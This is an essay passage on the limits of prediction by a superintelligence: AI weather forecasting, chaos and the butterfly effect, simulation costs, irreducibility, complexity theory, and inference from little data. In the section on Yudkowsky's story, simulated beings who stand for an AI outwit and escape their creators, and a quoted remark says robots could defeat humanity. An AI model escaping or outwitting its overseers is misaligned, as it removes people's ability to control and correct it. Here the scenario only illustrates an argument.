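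The end of the useful range has moved much less. Meteorologists often place it where the *anomaly correlation* falls to 0.6. This number compares the forecast's departures from normal weather with the real ones. It is 1 when the patterns match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangu-Weather is skilful for 9.3 days by this measure. Pangu-Weather dates from 2023, so the best current figure is probably somewhat higher, but 9.3 days is close to what Fuqing Zhang's group estimated in 2019 for physics-based forecasts.

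### Why 40 years of records were enough

Even this much skill once looked impossible for a method based on past weather records. In 1969, Lorenz considered the simplest such method, which is to find a past day whose weather matched today's and assume the same weather will follow. He searched five years of data and found no good match. According to a later calculation, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues discuss, the method would need about $10^{30}$ years of records.

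The number is so large because every independent feature of the weather makes a match less likely. Suppose a past day has a one-in-ten chance of resembling today in any one feature, such as the strength of the wind high above Japan. Finding a day that matches today on thirty such features would then take about $10^{30}$ days of records.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues give several reasons AI models needed so little data. The old calculation assumed the forecaster copies the closest past case. A neural network fits a smooth rule to all the cases at once, so it can forecast from a state that no one has recorded. It can also apply what happened in one region to similar conditions in another, so it doesn't need a match for a whole hemisphere. Its training data also leave out small, fast motions, such as those in individual clouds, where errors grow fastest.

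The calculation therefore applied to one method, though sceptics treated it as a limit on all forecasting from data. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would lack the data to predict some other system should say which method they assume it would use.

### Weather beyond the record

Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that networks trained on past weather can fail when the weather is unlike anything in the past. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zhang's group tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, FuXi, on heat, cold and wind beyond local records. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and the shortfall was larger when the weather broke the record by more. The European Centre's physics-based model did better.

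Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that the result is weak evidence about whether AI can handle new conditions. Each of those AI models gives a single forecast, and training it to minimise squared error makes it predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that next Tuesday will be either 30 °C or 40 °C, with equal odds. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is 35 °C, which will be 5 °C too low if the temperature reaches 40 °C. If we score only the days that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will underestimate how extreme they were.

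AI models that give probabilities allow a fairer test. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's raw physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For WeatherNext 2, the share was 9–17%. Statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to about the same level, but only by making it predict records too often. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI models up to ten days ahead and found that the models predicted heat and cold records better than the physics-based ensemble in almost every comparison. For wind, their advantage faded for the most extreme records and the longest forecasts.

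Two other 2026 papers compared single forecasts from AI and physics-based models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* found that the two kinds of forecast contain similar amounts of information about extremes, and that their ranking depends on whether the score penalizes misses or false alarms more heavily. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* found that the AI models GraphCast and FuXi did better than physics-based models in most settings, even for record-breaking events.

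So for temperature, the reported weakness came largely from the scoring. But a local record is only a mild test of how a model handles unfamiliar conditions. A 40 °C day was new to London in July 2022, while the training data contain many such days in Spain. A storm stronger than any in the training data, anywhere on Earth, would be a harder test, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues still list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models.

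Better inference also helped less with longer-range forecasts. In the tests by Wessel and colleagues, the AI models' advantage in forecasting extreme heat shrank from about 30% at twelve hours to 14–18% at five days.

### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead GraphCast could forecast from the best possible starting state. They took a date in 2020, ran the model forward from the ERA5 record of that day, and compared the result with the weather that followed. Then they calculated, for each of the roughly ten million numbers in the starting state, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. They moved every number slightly in the helpful direction and ran the forecast again:

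$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla E(s_{\text{old}})$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $E$ is the error of the whole forecast, $\nabla E$ is how fast that error changes with each number in the state, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. This is gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, except that the network stays fixed and its input changes. They began with two-day forecasts and lengthened them three days at a time, because the error of a long forecast depends on the starting state in too complicated a way to reduce it all at once.

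They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The ten-day error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they went on adjusting until the forecast covered 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary GraphCast forecasts are on day 5. For the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, a standard guide to large weather systems, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts still had measurable skill at 33 days. The version of GraphCast they used is too coarse to show anything much smaller than a large weather system.

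The method requires data on the weather it is meant to predict. To correct the starting state for 1 March, Vonich and Hakim used the weather of the rest of March. Their results are therefore hindcasts, and the researchers say that no one yet knows how to find such starting states in real time.

Hindsight also makes the result hard to interpret. With ten million numbers to adjust, the procedure may find a state that compensates for GraphCast's own faults instead of one closer to the true weather. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another model, Pangu-Weather. If the states were simply closer to the true weather, they should have helped both models about equally. In four-day forecasts, the adjusted states cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. That was Pangu-Weather's largest improvement, and some of its forecasts got worse.

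Part of the gap comes from ordinary differences between the models. Pangu-Weather takes in only one of the two moments that GraphCast starts from, leaves out some of the variables and works on a finer grid. In the earlier *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) adjusted the starting state for a single heatwave, and Pangu-Weather gained about as much as GraphCast. The larger sample suggests that the heatwave was a lucky case.

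Some evidence indicates that the adjustments partly correct real errors. They are about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the day's weather. On average, they strengthen the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon data suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding only the average adjustment to each starting state reduced the error by 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from adjustments specific to the day.

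Finding those adjustments without hindsight would be extremely demanding. In Vonich and Hakim's tests, a small random error in GraphCast doubled about once a day from day 3 onwards, which multiplies it by more than a hundred million by day 30. Longer forecasts also needed ever finer adjustments. To go beyond two weeks, they had to switch from arithmetic with about seven significant digits, which is already more precise than any weather station's measurements, to arithmetic with about sixteen.

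Vonich and Hakim nonetheless infer that, in the atmosphere itself, errors in small motions may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. They argue that if tiny errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast at 30 days. Their inference depends on whether small errors behave in GraphCast as they do in the real atmosphere.

### The missing butterfly effect

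The evidence suggests that AI hasn't broken the two-week limit. Selz and Craig took the uncertainty in a real estimate of the weather in June 2021, shrank it a thousandfold, and compared how it grew in Pangu-Weather and in a physics-based model called ICON. In ICON, the tiny errors grew very quickly for several hours before slowing down, as the theory of a finite forecast limit requires. In Pangu-Weather, they grew at almost the same slow rate as large errors. If errors in the real atmosphere grew this way, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

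Selz and Craig repeated the test on six AI models in their 2026 paper, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early error growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models it vanished when the researchers ran the same program on a different kind of processor. ICON showed a limit of 12–13 days, though the exact figure depends on how much error the user will tolerate.

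Newer models that give probabilities have not fixed this. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that four of them struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors (*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*). The clearest case was NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and AI. The other three started with as much small-scale uncertainty as the physics-based ensemble, which left little room for growth.

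Selz and Craig attribute the missing effect to errors in the training data. Even the best reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, has errors far larger than the tiny ones in their test, so a network is never trained on the effects of such small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to coarse-graining, because reanalyses leave out small-scale motions and AI models usually learn from snapshots hours apart.

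To separate the two explanations, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simple system devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small motions. A computer can generate the system's exact history, so the training data contain no measurement errors. They trained 12 identically designed networks on different versions of that history. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. One trained on the full history showed fast error growth much like the real effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Since the effect disappeared even with perfect data, coarse-graining is enough to remove it. Errors in the reanalysis may still contribute to its absence in the real weather models.

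They then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes as four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour network were skilful for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew fast and the skilful range fell to 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with Lorenz's system, because the 1-hour network runs 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up, and because it also produced small-scale motions that barely exist in ERA5.

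An experiment by Hassanzadeh and colleagues supports the same explanation. They trained networks to run the weather backwards, and these could reconstruct the past for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. This should be practically impossible with the equations of physics, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and reversing them makes any error grow very rapidly. The networks succeed because they have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one, in which less information is lost.

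This smoothness helps with ordinary forecasts, because the network learns the average effect of clouds on large weather systems and avoids the errors that would come from following each cloud. But it weakens the case for a 30-day intrinsic limit. In a model without the butterfly effect, an exact enough starting state can always extend the forecast, so it is less surprising that a search with hindsight finds states that work for a month. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere rather than another run of the model. They think AI models may lack the butterfly effect because it matters little for large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues allow for this possibility, since the standard picture of the effect itself relies heavily on physics-based simulations with known faults.

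### How much further could forecasts reach?

The practical limit can still increase. In Selz and Craig's ICON simulations, reducing the starting errors lengthened the forecast steadily until the errors were about a tenth of today's level. Below that, each further reduction added less than the one before. Fuqing Zhang's estimate of 15 days corresponds to roughly the same point, about five days beyond the practical limit in 2019.

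A superintelligence might gain some of those days without new instruments, by using existing observations to estimate today's weather more accurately. In the heatwave study, when Vonich and Hakim removed the small-scale part of their adjustments, the forecast still improved almost as much, so the useful corrections were to large features that present instruments can observe. But in the 2020 sample, the corrections to temperature and wind for one day had little in common with those for a few days later, so a superintelligence would have to work them out again for each forecast from that day's observations.

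AI has barely changed the evidence for the intrinsic limit yet. Current AI models are poorly suited to measuring it because they lack the process thought to cause it. Physics-based simulations still suggest a limit between 12 days and a little over 20, depending on the region and the definition. Vonich and Hakim have given a reason to doubt those figures, but they haven't shown that the true limit is higher. Single forecasts issued in advance would show this if they regularly stayed skilful for 25 or 30 days.

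## Is computing power the limit?

AI weather models can outperform physics-based ones with a fraction of the computing power, partly because they skip most of the fine detail in the air. At the other extreme, a superintelligence might try to predict a bacterium by simulating every atom in it from one cell division to the next.

### One bacterium, atom by atom

A bacterium such as *E. coli* fills about one cubic micrometre and contains roughly $10^{11}$ atoms. With plenty of food, it divides about every 20 minutes. The simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond ($10^{-15}$ seconds), because the lightest atoms vibrate roughly once every ten femtoseconds and longer steps would miss the motion. That makes about $10^{18}$ steps. At each one, the computer adds up the forces on every atom from a few hundred neighbours, which takes around $10^4$ operations per atom. The total is

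$$10^{11} \times 10^{18} \times 10^{4} = 10^{33} \text{ operations}$$

The fastest scientific supercomputers of 2025 did about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second, so one of them would need some 16 million years. The largest AI data centres do perhaps a thousand times as many, at lower precision, which would cut the time to 16,000 years. Adding processors would eventually stop helping, because the steps have to be computed in order. Even Anton 3, a computer built only to simulate molecules, takes roughly a microsecond per step for a small protein in water. At that pace, $10^{18}$ steps would take about 32,000 years, however many processors were used.

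The laws of physics allow far more efficient computers than today's. Under *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. If each operation erases a hundred bits, the simulation needs at least $3 \times 10^{14}$ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in three and a half days. At the efficiency of 2025's supercomputers, the simulation would use about 150 years of the world's electricity.

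*Bremermann's limit*, which follows from quantum mechanics and $E = mc^2$, caps the speed of a computer at about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second for each kilogram of its mass. At that speed, a one-kilogram computer would finish simulating the bacterium in less than a femtosecond. No one knows how to build a computer that comes close to either limit, but neither rules out the simulation.

A finished run would still show only one possible life of a bacterium, not the life of a particular one, because collisions between molecules magnify the smallest error in their starting positions almost at once. To learn how often different outcomes occur, the agent would need many runs, or a coarser model that counts molecules instead of tracking every atom, as existing whole-cell simulations do.

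### The cost of exact chemistry

The estimate above assumes that the computer can treat atoms as balls joined by fixed springs. But a cell lives by making and breaking chemical bonds, which depend on its electrons, and electrons obey the Schrödinger equation:

$$\hat{H}\psi = E\psi$$

Here $\hat{H}$ describes the forces and motions in the system, $E$ is its energy, and $\psi$ is the *wave function*, which the chemist wants to find. Because electrons repel one another, the chemist can't solve the equation for one electron at a time. The wave function has a value for every combination of positions of the $N$ electrons. On a grid with $K$ points in each direction, there are $K^{3N}$ values.

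Describing the wave function of the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom takes $10^{84}$ values, even on a grid with only ten points in each direction. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang, would have processed about $3 \times 10^{92}$ bits, enough to record the wave function of three water molecules on the same grid. A fourth molecule would multiply the number of values by $10^{30}$.

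Chemists therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory, replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point and estimates the effect of their interactions. The simplest version, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform soup. A more accurate method called GW models the interactions in more detail. LDA's cost grows roughly as $N^3$ and GW's as $N^4$. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, larger systems take this long on the same computer:

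| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The extra computing time doesn't always make predictions accurate enough. Materials scientists especially want to predict a crystal's *band gap*, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines such things as the colour of an LED. LDA often underestimates it by a factor of two or more. When van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev tested a full version of GW in 2006, it did much better but was still off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. A faster computer would not have removed those errors, because they came from the approximation.

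A superintelligence might find better approximations. Neural networks trained on quantum calculations for small groups of atoms can already estimate the forces in much larger groups, in computing time roughly proportional to the number of atoms, although they reproduce the errors in those calculations. Quantum computers could follow many interacting electrons without writing out the whole wave function, but no existing machine is large and reliable enough to do this for a protein. Whether a fast, accurate approximation exists for a given property is a mathematical fact that intelligence cannot change, and for most properties of living matter, no one has proved whether one exists.

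### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram thinks that many processes have no shortcut at all. He calls this *computational irreducibility*: no one can find the outcome faster than by working through every step. His standard examples are *cellular automata*, rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. In one of them, Rule 110, each new cell depends on the three cells above it (above left, directly above and above right). The new cell is 1 unless those three read 111, 100 or 000. Starting from a single 1, the first seven rows are

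```
      1
     11
    111
   1101
  11111
 110001
1110011
```

Further down, the pattern mixes regular stripes with irregular structures that collide and change. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find the millionth row in full is to compute essentially all the rows before it. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the same is true of much of nature. His reason is that a natural process is a computation, and any brain or AI that tries to predict it can only do computations of the same kind. He concludes that AI will never "solve science" completely.

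A complicated pattern is poor evidence that no shortcut exists for predicting it. Rule 90 fills a grid with 0s and 1s one row at a time, and a new cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells above left and above right is 1. If the first row is random, the grid looks like television static. But after 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1. The starting cells in between cancel out, so computing that cell takes one comparison instead of about half a million.

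Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, notes that Wolfram gave no formal proof of his claim and never made clear what counts as "as many steps" as the process itself. The paper considers several exact definitions. Under one, a process is irreducible if, as it gets longer, no other method's running time grows more slowly than its own. But a method whose running time grows at the same rate could still be ten times faster, and so predict the outcome early. Other definitions rule out only exact answers, or a single method that works in every case. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility blocks only predictions that must be perfectly precise, cover every case or extend over unlimited time, which are standards that no successful science meets, including astronomy.

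Nir Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 how a blurred view can be predictable when the full one is not. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of $N$, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule $g$ that predicts the blurred pattern directly:

$$P\left(f^{N}(x)\right) = g\left(P(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is a row of cells, $f^N$ is $N$ steps of the original rule, and $P$ is the blurring. The equation means that a forecaster can blur first and then take one step of the new rule, and get the same answer as running all $N$ steps of the original rule and blurring afterwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such rules for 240 of the 256 automata of this type, including Rule 110.

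Many physical systems follow simple laws at large scales even though their details are unpredictable. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) calls the message of irreducibility misleading, because the molecules of air in a room move chaotically while the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple gas law $pV = nRT$.

But a blurred description can be predictable without being useful. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that one blurred version of Rule 110 follows Rule 0, in which every cell turns white and stays white. That forecast is always right but gives almost no information about the original pattern. Averages work for a gas because no molecule matters more than the others, but a bacterium may have only one or two copies of a gene, and changing a single letter in it can make the bacterium resistant to an antibiotic.

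Wolfram agrees that shortcuts exist. He argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", or aspects that are easy to predict. He says in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that brains cope with the world by using these pockets. So he and his critics mostly disagree about how often the pockets include what people need to know.

Wolfram tested whether AI could find the pockets by training a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton and asking it to continue new ones for 64 steps. It got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only vaguely right. Another network gave similar results for the paths of three bodies under gravity, which he counts as evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible. The evidence from these tests is weak. The automaton network had only about 800,000 adjustable numbers, and its failure to find a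 shortcut doesn't show that none exists.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

In one respect, computation sets a stricter limit than chaos does. In 1990, the physicist Cristopher Moore described simple moving systems whose long-term future no algorithm can determine in general, even from an exactly known starting state. He showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions can act as a computer. The digits of the particle's position are the computer's memory, and its motion shifts and changes those digits as a program would. Asking whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then equivalent to asking whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can answer that question for every program.

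Moore's result requires a position with infinitely many meaningful digits. If a real ball is placed on a board one metre wide to within the width of an atom, its position holds about ten decimal digits, or 33 bits of memory, and heat would scramble some of those. A computer with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so an observer with enough time could always find out which. Turing's proof also does not rule out different methods that each work for a large class of programs, and it does not show that any particular cell or storm is unpredictable.

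Ganguly (2025) uses similar reasoning in *Dual Computational Horizons* to argue that an AI cannot, in general, calculate how far ahead its own predictions of chaotic systems will stay accurate. The paper only sketches a proof, and the claim concerns certainty about every possible system. Weather services get a good enough estimate of how far ahead their forecasts stay accurate by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

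### Hard problems with easy cases

Some sceptics rely on a different part of computer science, the theory of how the time a calculation takes grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in the class *NP* if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it.

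Protein folding once looked like a good example of what this theory puts out of reach. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a standard simplified model, the amino acids are beads on a grid, and some of them repel water. The best fold is the one that brings the most water-repelling beads together. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold in this model is NP-hard.

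In a 2020 blind test, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures that biologists had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results. Training had taken about eleven days on 128 processor cores.

The theorem and AlphaFold's success are compatible. The proof covers every possible chain, including ones designed to be as difficult as possible. A living cell can't solve NP-hard problems quickly either, so a protein that couldn't fold in a reasonable time would be of little use to it, and evolution has mostly kept proteins that can. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 measured structures and from related proteins in other species, which help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together as species evolve.

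Wolfram adds that people judge a predicted structure mainly by its general shape, which is easier to get right than the position of every atom. He finds that AlphaFold's predictions are often less accurate for complicated structures, and suspects that they would miss surprises in random chains. The worst-case proof may be more relevant to random chains, because evolution has not selected them to fold well.

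Critics of AI risk have argued from such hardness results that AI can never matter very much. Gwern sets out their premises in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. They claim that most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, and that an agent can solve such problems only when they are small. Even the best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, for slightly larger rewards that have only small effects in the long run.

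Gwern replies that every one of those premises is doubtful or false. The first ignores the difference between the worst case and the usual one. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. For 100 cities there are about $10^{156}$ routes, and Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that checking them all would take $10^{62}$ centuries even if every atom in the universe were a processor. But mathematicians have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 points. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also design a method for the particular cases it meets, use methods that are only probably right, or change the task, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor to guide their robots.

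Gwern also points out that complexity theory describes how the computation needed grows with the size of a problem, not how fast a given machine runs. Two agents facing the same limit can therefore differ in speed by a factor of a million, and small advantages can compound. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-hard problems, as long as they had better rules of thumb than ours.

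These replies refute the claim that hardness results make AI harmless, but they are weaker evidence that an AI could predict any particular system. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern, claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what an AI can do. But as a commenter argues in the LessWrong discussion *complexity no bar to ai*, the theory is still a decent guide to what is difficult, especially when it describes how much computation it takes, on average, to find an approximate answer.

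Finding an approximate answer can be hard too. In the problem 3-SAT, a computer receives a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three simple statements to be true, and must decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. If each condition involves three different variables, random guessing satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no quick method can guarantee a larger fraction for every list in which all the conditions can hold. To argue from a result like this that a superintelligence could not predict a real cell or lake, a sceptic would have to show that the prediction problem resembles these worst cases.

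### The fall of a famous conjecture

Many arguments about hardness rest on conjectures, and AI has refuted an important one. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, said that every method for 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of variables and $c$ is some constant greater than zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-written proof that this is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method, leaving out a less important factor, as

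$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than $n$. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and take logarithms to base 2, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 0.97 for a million variables, so the exponent is only 3% smaller than the $n$ of a brute-force search through every possibility. The ratio falls to 0.08 when $n$ reaches $10^{10{,}000}$. Because of the constants, Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's method beats brute force only when $n$ is above about $10^{10{,}000}$. The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But ordinary programs routinely solve practical problems of this type with millions of variables, because those problems are far from the worst case.

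P versus NP remains open. The new method also doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost no one would notice any immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). In the same interview, Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, said that the result opens the way to much more efficient computing in many areas. OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements will need significant further research, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

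The refutation does weaken the argument that even a superintelligence could never calculate certain things efficiently. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints a draft from two years earlier that listed the reasons for believing several hardness conjectures. For 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, the reasons were little more than the author's opinion and many people's failure to find a much faster method. Hundreds of papers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was also unproven. A sceptic who says that no one could ever calculate something efficiently should therefore say whether a theorem rules it out or people just haven't found a way.

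### What more computing has bought

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso found that computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the improvement in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, depending on the field. But steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. The percentages are hard to interpret because algorithms and data improved over the same decades, and in a statistical analysis their effects are easily mistaken for those of computing power.

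For chaotic systems, the pattern has a simple explanation. Suppose that reducing the starting error $\delta_0$ requires computing power $C$ that grows as $\delta_0^{-p}$, for some number $p$. Putting this into the formula for the forecast horizon gives

$$T \approx \frac{1}{p\lambda}\ln C + \text{constant}$$

Each tenfold increase in computing power then adds the same number of days to the forecast. Weather forecasts may gain even less. Halving the size of a model's boxes in all three directions, and the time step with it, takes 16 times as much computing power. In Palmer's illustration, each halving adds half as much forecast time as the one before. Three halvings add about 6.1 days to a seven-day forecast and require 4,096 times the original computing power.

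Results since then show that a new method can depart from the historical trend. Training an AI weather model takes extra computing, but a weather service only has to do it once, and each forecast after that takes very little. AlphaFold likewise replaced simulations of protein folding that had used enormous amounts of computing.

Both systems needed large amounts of data to do this. Biologists took about five decades to measure the 170,000 structures AlphaFold learned from. The AI weather models learned from decades of reanalysis, which depends on the kind of physics-based simulation that these models now outperform.

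## How much can be inferred without new measurements and experiments?

A much better reasoner might have needed far less data than AlphaFold and the AI weather models did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known case for this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where geniuses are common, stars begin to flicker, one each second. Each star either brightens or dims, which conveys one bit. The flickering stops after about four million bits, or seven weeks, and starts again ten years later. Physicists work out that each batch of bits is a picture of a five-dimensional space, and they look for the laws that describe how objects in it move. They have to revise those laws after the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

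The senders turn out to be running the simulation these people live in. The senders think so slowly that the people can study them for ages, outwit them and escape. The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders for humanity.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

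### Three frames of a falling apple

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined that claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Titotal grants that the earliest frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks at its centre shift more than those at its edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that the apple's speed is changing. But frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records nothing about the room.

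The video also lacks the evidence that would point to Newton's law, under which all masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. With no other forces, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, but the difference doesn't affect the argument). A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. In the video, the apples fall side by side. To explain this by attraction between masses, the AI would have to suppose an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times heavier than an apple. It could more simply suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating rocket.

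To measure the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even harder to get. It included a small drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about 1/2000 of a degree.

The best response separates thinking of a theory from confirming it. As a commenter on titotal's post points out, Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same force on an apple, so the video isn't evidence for Newton's theory over Einstein's. An AI would have to rank them by simplicity, and Einstein's equations are short for anyone who knows curved geometry. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out that geometry long before Einstein needed it. Even the rocket hypothesis supports this response, because Einstein built general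 relativity on the idea that nobody in a small sealed room can tell gravity from steady acceleration.

Yudkowsky may be right that a superintelligence would think of general relativity early, but it would still need measurements like Cavendish's or the astronomers' to know that the theory was true. A real AI would have those measurements because, as titotal acknowledges, it starts with humanity's scientific records rather than three frames of video.

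### The best possible reasoner

There is a formal ceiling on how much anyone can learn from data, and Yudkowsky states it in the story. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of $p$ predict that the next bit will be 1, and the others predict 0. With probability $p$ the bit is 1 and rules out a share $1-p$ of the probability. Otherwise it is 0 and rules out a share $p$. On average, the bit rules out

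$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At best, each bit halves the possibilities, so twenty bits can pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about seven million bits. A commenter on titotal's post cites an estimate that the laws of physics would take only about 500 bits to write down. If that is roughly right, a single frame contains far more bits than the laws would require. But bits don't help if they repeat earlier ones or are unrelated to the question.

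Ray Solomonoff devised *Solomonoff induction* in the 1960s as a method for using data as well as possible. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The forecaster discards every program whose output contradicts the data, then predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. Suppose the data are a hundred digits of 0101…. A 20-bit program that repeats 01 forever fits the data, and so does a 30-bit program that switches to all 1s after the hundredth digit. The shorter program has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much weight, so the forecaster expects the pattern to continue.

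A short argument shows how good this method is. Suppose that a program $K$ bits long really does produce the data, without any randomness. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1 (the programs must be written in a code that ensures this). Each time the forecaster predicts wrongly, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong side and disappears. After $m$ mistakes, at most $2^{-m}$ is left. The true program is never wrong, so its weight of $2^{-K}$ must still be there:

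$$2^{-K} \leq 2^{-m}, \quad\text{so}\quad m \leq K$$

If the source takes 500 bits to describe, the forecaster will make at most 500 mistakes, however long the data continue. But a program that produces a webcam's pixels has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics. Another commenter argues that this description would be much longer than the laws, and that the method might even select stranger laws if they made the camera easier to describe.

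The ideal agent AIXI adds actions to this method. It considers every plan $\pi$ and picks the one with the highest expected reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_q w_q V_q(\pi)$$

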